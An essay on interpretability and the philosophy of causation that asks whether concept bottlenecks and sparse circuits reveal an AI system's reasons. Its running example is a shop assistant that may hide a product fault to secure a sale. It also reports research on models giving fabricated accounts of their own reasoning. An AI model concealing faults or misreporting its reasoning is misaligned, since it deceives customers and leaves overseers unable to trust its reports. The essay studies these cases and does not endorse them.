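# What a transparent causal pathway does and does not reveal about an AI system's reasons

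## What is being asked when we ask why an AI system acted

Interpretability is the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Researchers often describe their aim as finding out why a system did what it did, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) defines the field in nearly those words. Part of that job has become easy for a few recent systems, because their designers built them so that anyone can compute how much certain internal parts contributed to an output. Philosophers have long distinguished the causes of a person's movements from the person's reasons for acting. Whether an exact account of the causes inside an AI system also gives its reasons depends partly on engineering and partly on what a reason is.

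### How a network turns an input into an output

Most AI systems that write text rely on a neural network, which is in effect a very long piece of arithmetic. Software cuts the incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a series of layers, which contain many small parts called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero:

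a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and a is the value that the neuron passes on. Language models also contain attention heads, which have their own weights and carry information from one position in the text to another. After the last layer, the network holds a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. For each token in its vocabulary, it multiplies these numbers by a separate row of weights and adds the results to get that token's score as the possible next token. The scores become probabilities, a program around the network picks a token and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again.

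In this report, a "unit" is any internal part of a network whose value someone can read and change. It can be a neuron, a weight, a concept with a human label, or a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of many neurons' values. A causal pathway is a chain of units through which an input produces an output.

Training sets a neural network's weights by starting with more or less random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's predictions. According to OpenAI, engineers design the rules of training, but the network that emerges has so many tangled connections that people struggle to make sense of it. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any run, and can precisely alter any number along the way. This access has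 not led to understanding. For any input, researchers can produce a complete trace of the computation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation and which formally proves that this input gives this output. They consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Someone could check every line of the trace and still have no idea what the model would have written if the user had phrased the question slightly differently.

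Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe evidence that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated properties of the input. This has led researchers to suppose that networks store features as overlapping directions in activation space, which lets them represent more features than they have neurons. Williams and colleagues also insist on distinguishing the vehicle of a representation from its content, which interpretability researchers often blur. The vehicle is the internal item, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what that item represents, such as "the user wants a short answer". Finding a vehicle is a separate task from establishing its content.

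Researchers can sometimes both trace the causal pathway behind a behaviour and explain what its parts do. OpenAI trained small models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. It then looked for the smallest circuit that could close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. In that circuit, two neurons near the input detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head in a later layer copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This seems to leave little unexplained about such a simple behaviour. However, large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in these small models, and most of the behaviours people want explained are much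 more complex.

### Process, difference and reason

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may want to know the process that produced the output, the factor that made the difference, or the reason for which the system acted. People switch between these questions, usually without harm, because in ordinary life the answers tend to be available together, but it is possible to have one answer without the others.

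Even in very simple systems, an event can be part of the process that produces an outcome without making a difference to whether the outcome occurs. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that the word "cause" covers two relations, production and dependence. Suppose a neuron fires and sets off an alarm, and its firing also blocks a backup neuron that would otherwise have set off the same alarm. The first neuron produced the alarm, but the alarm did not depend on it. Some philosophers reject this split and hold that only production is causation. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories and finds that none of them reduces causation completely to something else, though several pick out useful concepts of cause. Whichever view is right, a person might want to know what produced an outcome or what it depended on.

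A difference-maker is a factor that would change the outcome if it were changed from outside the system. Such a change is an intervention, which sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the system to respond as it normally would. A falling barometer needle accompanies storms, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. By this test, air pressure makes a difference to the storm and the needle does not. David Lewis gave a related definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, in which one event causally depends on another if it would occur if the other did and would not occur if the other did not. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, made tracing such patterns of dependence central to explanation. Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because an engineer, unlike a neurologist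 with a patient, can overwrite one value in the middle of a computation, run the same input again and compare the two outputs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a motivating reason as a consideration in the light of which someone acts. It distinguishes this from whatever would justify the act and from whatever else might explain it. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona because he has come to believe she is unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing, but the fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains it. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, because he is thinking about that when he acts and not about his own beliefs. From here on, "reason" means a motivating reason.

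Suppose a woman walks out halfway through a meeting after her phone buzzes. A physiologist with perfect instruments could trace every step from the buzz, through the activity in her brain, to the contraction of her leg muscles. Even if we also knew that she would have stayed had the phone not buzzed, we would not know whether she left to take the call or had been waiting for an excuse to miss a vote. She may have had both thoughts, and as the philosopher Donald Davidson observed, a person can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. The physiologist's record may well include whatever in her brain amounts to her reason, but nothing in the record would identify it as her reason, so someone who had only the record could not tell whether she was being conscientious or evasive.

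The complaint is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, mocks the idea that he is there because his bones and sinews bend in a certain way. He says he is there because the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and he thought it right to stay. If he had judged it better to run, he adds, the same bones and sinews would long ago have been in Megara or Boeotia. This is an argument about difference-making, since changing only the judgement changes where Socrates is. A modern reader will reply that a different judgement would have required a different brain state. That is fair, but we would still have to know which brain state was the judgement.

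### A summary that leaves out a fault

In an invented example of the same problem, a shop's AI assistant writes short product summaries for customers. A customer who wants to put up some shelves asks about a cordless drill. The assistant has the product file, which records a known fault that makes the battery drain quickly in cold weather. The shop has instructed the assistant to keep summaries to three sentences. The assistant writes three accurate sentences about power, weight and price, and leaves out the fault.

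The assistant may have been keeping the summary short, as instructed. It may have judged that a cold-weather fault did not matter to someone drilling indoors, or it may have meant to keep the customer ignorant so that the sale would go through. The three sentences of the summary are the same in each case. The assistant may also have acted for no reason, as a knee does in a reflex, in which case words like "judged" and "meant" do not apply.

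A trace of the computation would show how each word came to be there, but the omission is harder to explain. Hall holds that omissions can stand in relations of dependence but not of production. The drill example supports this, since the process produced three sentences but no step produced the absence of a fourth. An engineer can look up the low scores of the words that might have begun a sentence about the battery. To learn what kept them low, she has to compare this run with others where something differed.

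Suppose she reruns the request without the three-sentence limit, and the fault appears in the answer. This shows that the limit made a difference, but it doesn't establish that the assistant left out the fault to keep the answer short, though that may be the reason. An assistant trying to hide the fault might do so only when a length limit gave it an excuse, just as the woman in the meeting might have needed the phone to buzz before she could slip away. More reruns, with other changes, might distinguish between these explanations.

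She also cannot rely on asking the assistant. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports experiments with similar omissions. The researchers inserted a thought into a model's written reasoning, such as a worry about the use of Einstein's name in pseudoscience, and then asked the model why it had left out the expected item. Their categories for the answers include admitting the inserted thought's influence, fabricating a specific but false causal story, and evading the question with phrases like "multiple factors and preferences". An assistant's own account of the missing fault is therefore also behaviour that needs to be explained.

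### What "transparent" can mean

Since asking is unreliable, looking inside has an obvious appeal. But people who call a system transparent may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean only that the weights can be inspected. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word this way when it describes neural networks as "structurally transparent" although their inner workings elude understanding. Creel's standard for structural transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* is much stricter. She holds that a program has it only when someone understands how the code brings about the result, and that being able to read the code is not enough. By her standard, the shop's assistant is opaque even if the shop prints out every weight.

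A stronger claim is that one can trace how much each unit contributed to an output. This is easy at the last step of an ordinary network, because a token's score is a sum and each term is one unit's share. It gets harder further back. If a later value is the product of two earlier ones, say 2 times 3, then setting either to zero reduces the product from 6 to zero, and there is no single correct way to divide the 6 between them. Designers who want exact contributions have to build the network so that the parts are added together at some chosen point.

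The strongest claim is that the contributions also carry human labels, so an engineer reads "brevity" instead of a neuron's number. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model with labelled concepts and exact contributions. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available model that is interpretable by design. Labels also bring a risk. Madsen and colleagues warn that when a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's internal values) detects a concept, this shows that the information can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it.

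In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considered whether a person can hold a whole model in mind, whether each part of it has an intuitive explanation, and whether its learning procedure is well understood. Lipton remarked that human beings are transparent in none of these ways. We still learn one another's reasons every day, if imperfectly, so a transparent mechanism cannot be necessary for knowing a reason. Whether it is sufficient is much harder to say.

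Suppose the shop's assistant is transparent in the strongest sense, the printout for the drill summary shows a large contribution from a concept labelled "brevity", and turning this concept down makes the fault appear. One engineer will think the matter is settled, while another will say that they have found a cause but still lack the reason. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) reports a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers that would support the second view. He proposes that interpretability should describe a system through propositions about its goals and its models of the world. A concept such as "brevity" is not by itself a proposition.

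Four views of what a system's reason is underlie the engineers' disagreement. On the most permissive view, an explanation of why the system acted is complete if it correctly identifies the units responsible and correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed them. A second view is that the reason is a higher-level state, such as a goal or a judgement of relevance, which different units might carry on different occasions. A third, more demanding view is that a system acts for a reason only when it represents some consideration and acts because of what it represents. Finally, some philosophers hold that having a reason consists in a pattern in what a system does and would do across many situations, whatever machinery produces it.

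## The view that a guaranteed causal role is explanation enough

One of the two engineers looked at the printout, turned brevity down, saw the fault appear in the summary and asked no further questions. Her position has several strengths. She can name the unit responsible, she knew how far the scores would move before she changed it, and she has not had to decide whether software can want or intend anything. A well-developed theory of causation also supports her.

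### Causes as answers to what-if questions

The theory is interventionism. Its central condition, which McDonald quotes from Woodward in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, is that X causes Y if and only if there are background circumstances in which an intervention on X alone would change Y. Woodward (2007) requires only that Y would change for some values of the other variables, so a light switch counts as a cause of the light even though it does nothing during a power cut.

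According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention on X to test its effect on Y must be the only thing that sets X's value. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, or be caused by something that does, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial breaks these rules if being given a pill makes patients recover even though the drug in it does nothing. The size of X's effect is the value of Y with X at one setting minus its value with X at another, with background conditions held the same.

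Interventionists accept that omissions can be causes and effects. A gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death, because watering it would have kept it alive. An engineer can therefore look for the causes of the missing sentence about the battery.

Woodward adds that the patterns of dependence in an explanation must hold under some range of changes. In effect, a good explanation lets us work out whether something would still have happened if conditions had been different and, if not, what would have happened instead.

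The case of the woman who left the meeting shows how much we can learn by applying the standard. The physiologist's record did not identify her reason, but it covered only what she did and the fact that she would have stayed had the phone not buzzed. If we also knew what she would have done had the caller been a salesman, had the vote been an hour later, or had a colleague offered to take the call, we would have a good idea whether she was being conscientious or evasive. Someone who knew every answer of this kind would know everything a test could reveal about her leaving. If two people agreed on all these answers and still disagreed about her reason, it is hard to see what they would be disagreeing about.

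Woodward's theory also allows psychological and social causes as well as neural ones. Franklin-Hall (2016) observes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that high-level features can meet his condition just as well as fine-grained physical ones. Both brevity and the numbers that encode it can therefore be causes of the omission, but choosing between the two descriptions takes a further principle, such as proportionality.

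An engineer can answer any what-if question about an ordinary network by changing something and running it again. But then she learns the answer from the experiment, and any explanation she offers comes afterwards. An explanation that let her predict the result would be better.

### How Steerling-8B guarantees each contribution

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B to make such predictions possible. Most language models write strictly from left to right, but Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, using the text before the block and whatever it has already filled in. Most of the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. The transformer produces a list of numbers, h, for each blank. In an ordinary model, h would go straight to the last step, which scores every possible token.

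Madsen and colleagues put a concept bottleneck in between. Two small networks read h and give each concept an activation between 0 and 1. One handles concepts with human labels, which come from a library of more than 33,000. The other handles about three times as many concepts, which the model formed during training without labels. Each concept also has a fixed direction in activation space. The bottleneck multiplies each direction by the concept's activation and adds up the results. It then adds back the residual, which is the part of h that the concepts don't reproduce.

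The last step is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token (its logit) splits into separate terms:

logit(y) = Σ activation(c) × alignment(c, y) + residual(y)

The sum runs over all the concepts c. Alignment is a fixed number for each concept and token, and it measures how strongly the concept's direction favours token y. If a concept has an activation of 0.7 and an alignment of 2.0, it contributes exactly 1.4 to the sum. Anyone can calculate, without running the model, that halving the activation takes away 0.7 and setting it to zero takes away 1.4.

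The prediction holds only with the background fixed, as in Woodward's condition. Madsen and colleagues define the residual as whatever the concepts do not account for. If the program recalculated it after an edit, the residual would restore everything the edit removed, and the score would not change. The engineer therefore has to freeze the residual before she changes the concept.

Exactness of this kind is cheap. Because the residual makes up any difference, the sum would come out right even if the concepts were gibberish. Madsen and colleagues recognize the danger, and warn that a dominant residual would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Their training procedure therefore penalizes the model for leaving too much to the residual, and randomly suppresses the residual so that the model learns to rely on it less. They also set out five conditions that an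 inherently interpretable model has to meet:

- Nativeness: the units that the explanation cites take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how far an intervention will move the output, before anyone carries it out.
- Validity: the interventions are of a kind that the model's training prepared it for, such as setting a concept to a value within its usual range.
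- Interpretation: each label accurately describes what its unit encodes.
- Coverage: the cited units account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the residual openly.

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness. The way the additive bottleneck computes its sums guarantees nativeness and agreement with a tolerance of zero, but no way of computing sums can guarantee that a label is correct. Madsen and colleagues also state that the guarantee covers specified questions about attribution, and that they do not claim people can understand the entire model.

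Some evidence suggests that the library's names fit its concepts. In one study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it without knowing where the names came from. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by other people scored 3.50, and the closest wrong names scored 2.72. Madsen and colleagues say that this does not certify every concept. The study also tested whether a name suits a body of text, and a unit in the trained model might still encode something more than its name. Concepts account for about 89% of the total size of the contributions in the instruction-following version of Steerling-8B, but that figure includes unlabelled concepts. Any one score can draw on up to 32 labelled concepts and 128 unlabelled ones, so a printout could consist largely of entries that nobody has named.

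The guarantee also stops applying when someone intervenes before the bottleneck. To steer what the model writes about, Guide Labs adds a concept's direction to the transformer's internal values over many layers. In a test on a late pretraining version with 72 randomly chosen concepts, roughly a third never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such injections in training. After they added some to a later stage, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The formula for the last step could not predict the failure because it describes only what an active concept does to the output, not what makes a concept active.

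### What the guarantee costs

Many researchers have assumed that a model built for people to understand must be weaker. If that penalty grew with model size, the guarantee would be of little use for the systems people worry about most. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The module slightly changed how performance scaled, but they found no penalty that grew with scale. Larger models also passed more of each prediction through concepts. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B on unseen text, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

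The base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The instruction-following version did worse by comparison, averaging 33.6% on a different set of tests where LLaMA3 8B averaged 55.4%. All these comparison models are small and date from 2023 to early 2025. The scaling results are encouraging, but nobody has yet built a model of this kind that performs nearly as well as the strongest current systems.

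If Guide Labs had removed the residual, the concepts would have accounted for everything by definition. It kept the residual because the model was noticeably less capable without it. Some of what Steerling-8B does well therefore seems to depend on information that its concepts, labelled or not, don't capture.

### Circuits small enough to read

Everything before the bottleneck in Steerling-8B is still a dense transformer, with connections that are hard to interpret, but OpenAI's sparse models are meant to be readable throughout. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained these models on Python code, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest of them. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and used an algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that could do each one.

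The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. It stores the type of the opening mark as one number, positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. The sign of that number determines which mark closes the string.

The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, since they worked without the rest of the model, and necessary, since the model failed without them. Gao and colleagues disabled a part by freezing it at its average value across the training text, so that it carried no information about the current example. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, applied to many units at once. The same search on dense models of similar ability produced circuits about 16 times as large.

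Another circuit better supports the engineer who stopped asking. It determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit produces a signal at each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted two ways this method would fail. In a very long nested list, the average would fall and the model would write one closing bracket instead of two. Stray opening brackets in a comment would raise the average and lead the model to write two where one was correct. Both predictions held, and the long lists also caused errors in comparable dense models.

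We can therefore fully explain why the model closed a nested list with one bracket by saying that the list was so long that the average fell too low. For behaviour this simple, the permissive view seems correct.

It is much less clear how far the method extends. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, spent about a day of a researcher's time on each, and explained one of them only in part. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. The team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it warns that more capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply. Gao and colleagues also accept that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test, and a pruned circuit can be an inaccurate description of the sparse model it came from.

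Even in the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The others may matter for different tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether one short description could cover everything a single weight is used for. They removed a weight, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least three-quarters of what the model had lost, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than a quarter. The rule also had to work on new text.

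On Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed, as did 9.6% of those from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. Their abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the nonzero weights sampled from even the better model failed. They regard their figures as a lower bound, because the rules could refer only to nearby words and could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the quotation-mark circuit failed badly when the rule could refer only to the current token, but passed when the rule could refer back eight tokens.

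They also stress that a rule of this kind shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. In one of their case studies, a neuron looked like a simple detector of speech verbs because it responded most strongly to words such as "announced" and "whispered". They examined its connections one by one and found that some responded to speech verbs, others lowered the neuron's activation for verbs of thinking such as "believed", and several responded to commas and full stops. "Speech verbs" was a fair summary of when the neuron was most active, but it left out most of the neuron's inputs.

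### The missing fault in numbers

Suppose the shop's assistant now produces a printout in the style of Steerling-8B. It has written its third sentence about the drill and will either stop there or go on to mention the battery fault. The invented figures below are contributions to the logit for omitting the fault minus the logit for including it, so positive numbers make omission more likely.

| Unit | Contribution |
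|---|---|
| Brevity | +1.4 |
| Customer service | +0.5 |
| Legal risk | −0.6 |
| Residual | +0.9 |
| Total | +2.2 |

With only two options, a total of d gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so the assistant leaves out the fault with a probability of about 0.90. If the engineer sets brevity to zero and freezes everything else, the total falls to 0.8 and the probability to about 0.69. She can work this out with a calculator, and the model's output will match her result.

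Brevity makes the largest contribution, yet without it the assistant would still omit the fault about seven times in ten. Removing the residual instead would lower the probability of omission to 0.79. She would have to remove both to make the assistant more likely to mention the fault than not. The effect of brevity also depends on what else is present. Removing it lowers the probability of omission by 21 percentage points when the residual is present and by 31 when the residual is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when causes do not simply add up, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. Here the contributions to the logit are exact and fixed, but no single number measures how much brevity affected whether the customer heard about the battery.

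The printout doesn't show why the brevity unit was active. A small network computed its activation from h, which came from the whole transformer. The unit may have responded to the shop's three-sentence limit, or the model may have learned during training to be brief whenever a product file contained something that would put a buyer off. The printout would be the same either way. The engineer could replace the fault with a harmless detail of the same length and see whether the activation dropped. She could also blank out the shop's instruction, which is a fair test in Steerling-8B because the model trained on text full of blanks and so treats a blank as missing information. But these are experiments on the entire network, and she has no formula for predicting their results.

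The residual supplies 0.9 of the 2.2, or about 41%, which is far more than its average share in Steerling-8B of roughly 11%. But a low average is little help to someone investigating one suspicious answer, because a model could have excellent coverage overall and poor coverage in the cases that matter. The invented table is also easier to interpret than a real one would be, since it has no unlabelled concepts.

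The label may also be wrong, or at least incomplete. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage, and their example is a unit labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An engineer could still use the printout to predict correctly the effect of changing the unit, so the explanation would be causally faithful, but the label would leave out part of what the unit encodes. The unit labelled "brevity" might likewise carry the information that the next fact would discourage a buyer. The contribution would still be 1.4 and the probability would still fall to 0.69. An engineer who read only the label would report that the assistant was keeping things short, and she might be badly mistaken.

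Leakage is a predictable result of training, because the model can make better predictions by putting extra information into a concept's activation. Guide Labs tried to prevent it by often replacing the model's own activations with the correct labels during training. It phased this out by the end, since a model in use has no correct labels. After the final training on instructions, the measured overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts nearly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.9. The greater overlap makes it harder to tell which information belongs to which concept, though it doesn't prove that any particular label leaks.

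A correct label can also mislead people about what an intervention will do. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, as expected. But unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept's direction pointed away from them. The arithmetic fully explains this, but nobody could have predicted it from the label. Guide Labs changed its method so that suppressing a concept does not affect such words.

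A defender of the permissive view can reply that these gaps are just unanswered what-if questions. If the engineer varies the length limit, the seriousness of the fault and the customer's plans for the drill, she will find out what turns the brevity unit on, and with enough tests she will discover any leak. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that the guarantee is enough. The guarantee covers what a unit does to the output. To find out whether "brevity" is the right word for the unit, the engineer has to study what it responds to, which she can't learn by turning it up and down and watching the output.

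She would also have to decide how to report her findings. She could give the shop's owner a long, accurate list of activations and their effects, or she could say that the assistant was keeping the summary short. On another day, the assistant might keep the summary short through different activations, and the owner would reasonably want to know what the two lists had in common.

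## The view that the reason lies at a higher level than the units

The shop's owner asked what the two lists of activations had in common. The obvious answer is that the assistant was trying to keep the summary short on both days, although different units carried that aim. Philosophers have held much the same view of human minds since Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that one mental state can take many physical forms. If the view also fits AI systems, the assistant's reason is a state such as a goal or a judgement of relevance. This state depends on the units, because it could not change unless they did, but it is not identical to any particular set of them.

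The engineer may object that she has already explained the omission. Her printout listed every term in the sum, and it showed activations but no aim.

### Whether the aim has any work left to do

Jaegwon Kim raised this objection against the causal power of minds in general. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough* summarizes a version in which he supposes that mental states cause things and derives a contradiction from four more premises. The first three are that a mental state cannot change without some physical change, that a physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and that mental properties are not identical to physical ones. The fourth is the exclusion principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* quotes from Kim. It says that no single event can have more than one sufficient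 cause at any given time.

Suppose a woman's intention to take a call makes her legs move. Some state of her brain was enough to move them, and if that state is distinct from her intention, the exclusion principle implies that the intention did not cause the movement. The premise that there is a sufficient physical cause rests on a general confidence in physics in the case of a brain, but anyone can check it in a network, because the input and the weights determine every activation, and the activations determine every score.

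However, the argument would also rule out the causes the engineer accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, it threatens every property that different physical states can realize, including those that biologists and geologists cite. An activation of 0.7 is such a property, since two chips can store the same number in different patterns of charge. If the aim causes nothing because the activations already account for the behavior, then the activations cause nothing either, because the charges account for it, and her printout lists no causes. Some philosophers conclude that the argument must contain a mistake. Others think we still have to explain how a higher-level state could cause anything, even if we are sure that it does.

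Kim, among others, denies that there is a single higher-level state to explain. On his view, pain in a human and pain in an octopus are different states that share a name. By the same reasoning, the assistant's aim on Monday and its aim on Tuesday would be two different states, and the owner's question about what they had in common would have no interesting answer.

Another reply is that the two levels explain different things. When someone hails a cab, the physical state of her brain explains the exact movement of her arm, and her belief explains why that movement counts as hailing a cab. Similarly, the activations might explain why the assistant wrote these particular three sentences, and the aim might explain why it wrote only three. This reply is appealing because the owner didn't ask about the wording. But whatever produced exactly these sentences also ensured that there were three of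 them, so the activations seem to explain the brevity too.

### Sophie and the scarlet target

Stephen Yablo replied to the exclusion argument in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Shown a scarlet target, she pecks. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so by Kim's principle its being red did nothing. Yet red is what she responds to, and if we were told that she pecked because the target was scarlet, we would wrongly expect her to ignore a crimson one. Yablo requires a cause to be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Woodward's post *Proportionality* explains that "scarlet" is too narrow here and "some colour or another" is too broad, because Sophie does not peck at targets of every colour.

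Yablo applied this to the mind by comparing a mental state to red and the brain state that carries it to scarlet. Menzies, in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, separates two claims in the argument: that a general property doesn't lose its causal influence to a more specific version of itself, and that mental properties are related to neural ones as general to specific, or in a very similar way. The second claim is easier to doubt. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that different specific versions of a general property must be incompatible, and that mental and physical properties don't meet this requirement. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, but nothing obvious prevents a network from carrying the aim to be brief in two sets of units at once.

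A later version of the reply does without the comparison to colours. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, hold that a property F makes a difference to a property G when two conditions are met:

- In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
- In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

This is stricter than Woodward's basic condition, which requires only that some change to the cause would change the effect. In Sophie's case, red passes both tests, but scarlet fails the second because if the target had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and she would still have pecked.

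List and Menzies apply the test to an experiment that Woodward (2008) brought into the debate in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same rate, so different sequences can carry the same intention. If the particular sequence that preceded a reach had not occurred, another would probably have carried the same intention, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the particular firing sequence, caused the reach.

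List and Menzies call this downward exclusion. It reverses Kim's result, but it doesn't always happen. If the trainers had rewarded Sophie only for crimson, crimson would make the difference and red would not. In other systems both levels pass the test, because even a slight change in how the higher-level state is carried would make the effect disappear. List and Menzies therefore treat the exclusion principle as true of some systems and false of others. This is useful for studying networks, because an engineer can change the activations while preserving what she takes to be the aim, and see whether the summary stays short.

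Kim answered that he meant causation as production, not mere dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production well enough for it to settle the matter. They add that something can be sufficient for an outcome without causing it. For example, a man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to become pregnant, but the pill is not the cause.

If Hall is right about omissions, no activation produced the omission of the battery sentence from the drill summary. So production doesn't help the engineer here, though it is a natural way to think about a network, where numbers combine to yield other numbers. The activations and the aim can be compared only as difference-makers, and on that basis the aim may well be the better explanation.

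### A unit at 7.3

Suppose one unit in the shop's assistant had the value 7.3 when it finished the third sentence. If this unit is above 5, the assistant stops. Otherwise it goes on to mention the fault. "The unit was at 7.3" passes the first of List and Menzies' tests but fails the second, because the assistant would also have stopped at 6. "The unit was above 3" fails the first, because the assistant would have continued at 4. Only "the unit was above 5" passes both. List and Menzies make the same point about a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more. A patient who took exactly 150 mg recovered because the dose was at least 150 mg.

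An explanation that cites 7.3 is true but too specific. An engineer who relied on it might expect turning the unit down to 6 to change the output, but it wouldn't. Real networks contain units like this. In OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, for example, only the sign of the stored number affects the output.

Researchers often test a unit by setting it to zero and seeing whether the output changes. Here it would, showing that the unit matters, but the result would be the same whether the output depended on the unit's value being exactly 7.3, above 5 or above 1. To distinguish these possibilities, they have to try values in between.

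How much detail is too much also depends on what we want to explain. In the invented printout for the drill summary, brevity contributed 1.4 to the total. We need that figure to explain the exact probability of omission, because any other contribution would have given a different probability. But suppose the program around the network always picks the likelier option, and we want to know why the fault was missing. Without brevity, the total would still have been positive and the assistant would still have left out the fault, so brevity affected only the probability of omission.

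"Above 5" still describes one unit, while "the assistant was keeping the summary short" attributes an aim to the assistant. Franklin-Hall distinguishes making a single cause coarser from replacing a detailed account of many causal relations with a simple one. In her example of the first, a car crashes on a bend, and we can say that it was going at 50 mph or that it was going at over 30. She thinks proportionality could favour the higher level only in cases of this first kind. Moving from 7.3 to "above 5" is one of these cases, but moving from a whole circuit to an aim is one only if we can treat the aim as a single variable and say which states of the circuit count as having it.

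### When lower-level detail stops mattering

Woodward has a more general account of when such a move is legitimate. In Woodward (2018), *Explanatory Autonomy*, the central notion is conditional irrelevance. Let X be a higher-level variable, Y the lower-level variables and E the thing we want to explain. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X when:

- some interventions on X would change E;
- some interventions on Y would change E;
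- once we hold X at a given value, no further intervention on Y that is consistent with that value would change E.

A gas is the standard example. Its pressure depends on what its molecules are doing, but if we fix the temperature, volume and amount of gas, the pressure is the same for practically every arrangement of the molecules compatible with those values. We can therefore explain the pressure without mentioning any particular molecule.

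In the shop's assistant, X might be whether the assistant is aiming at brevity, Y the activations, and E whether the fault appears. The engineer would look for many internal states in which the assistant has this aim, move the network from one to another, and check that the fault still does not appear. She would then move the network to states without the aim and check that the fault appears again. Causal abstraction, which matches interventions on a detailed model with interventions on a simpler one, formalizes this kind of test.

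If the assistant passed, the engineer could say that it left out the fault to keep the summary short, provided that such an aim can be a reason. She could still accept that the units did something, because the second condition requires that changing the units can change the outcome, and the units also determine whether the assistant has the aim. This seems to me a better answer to Kim than downward exclusion, because nobody has to choose between the aim and the units.

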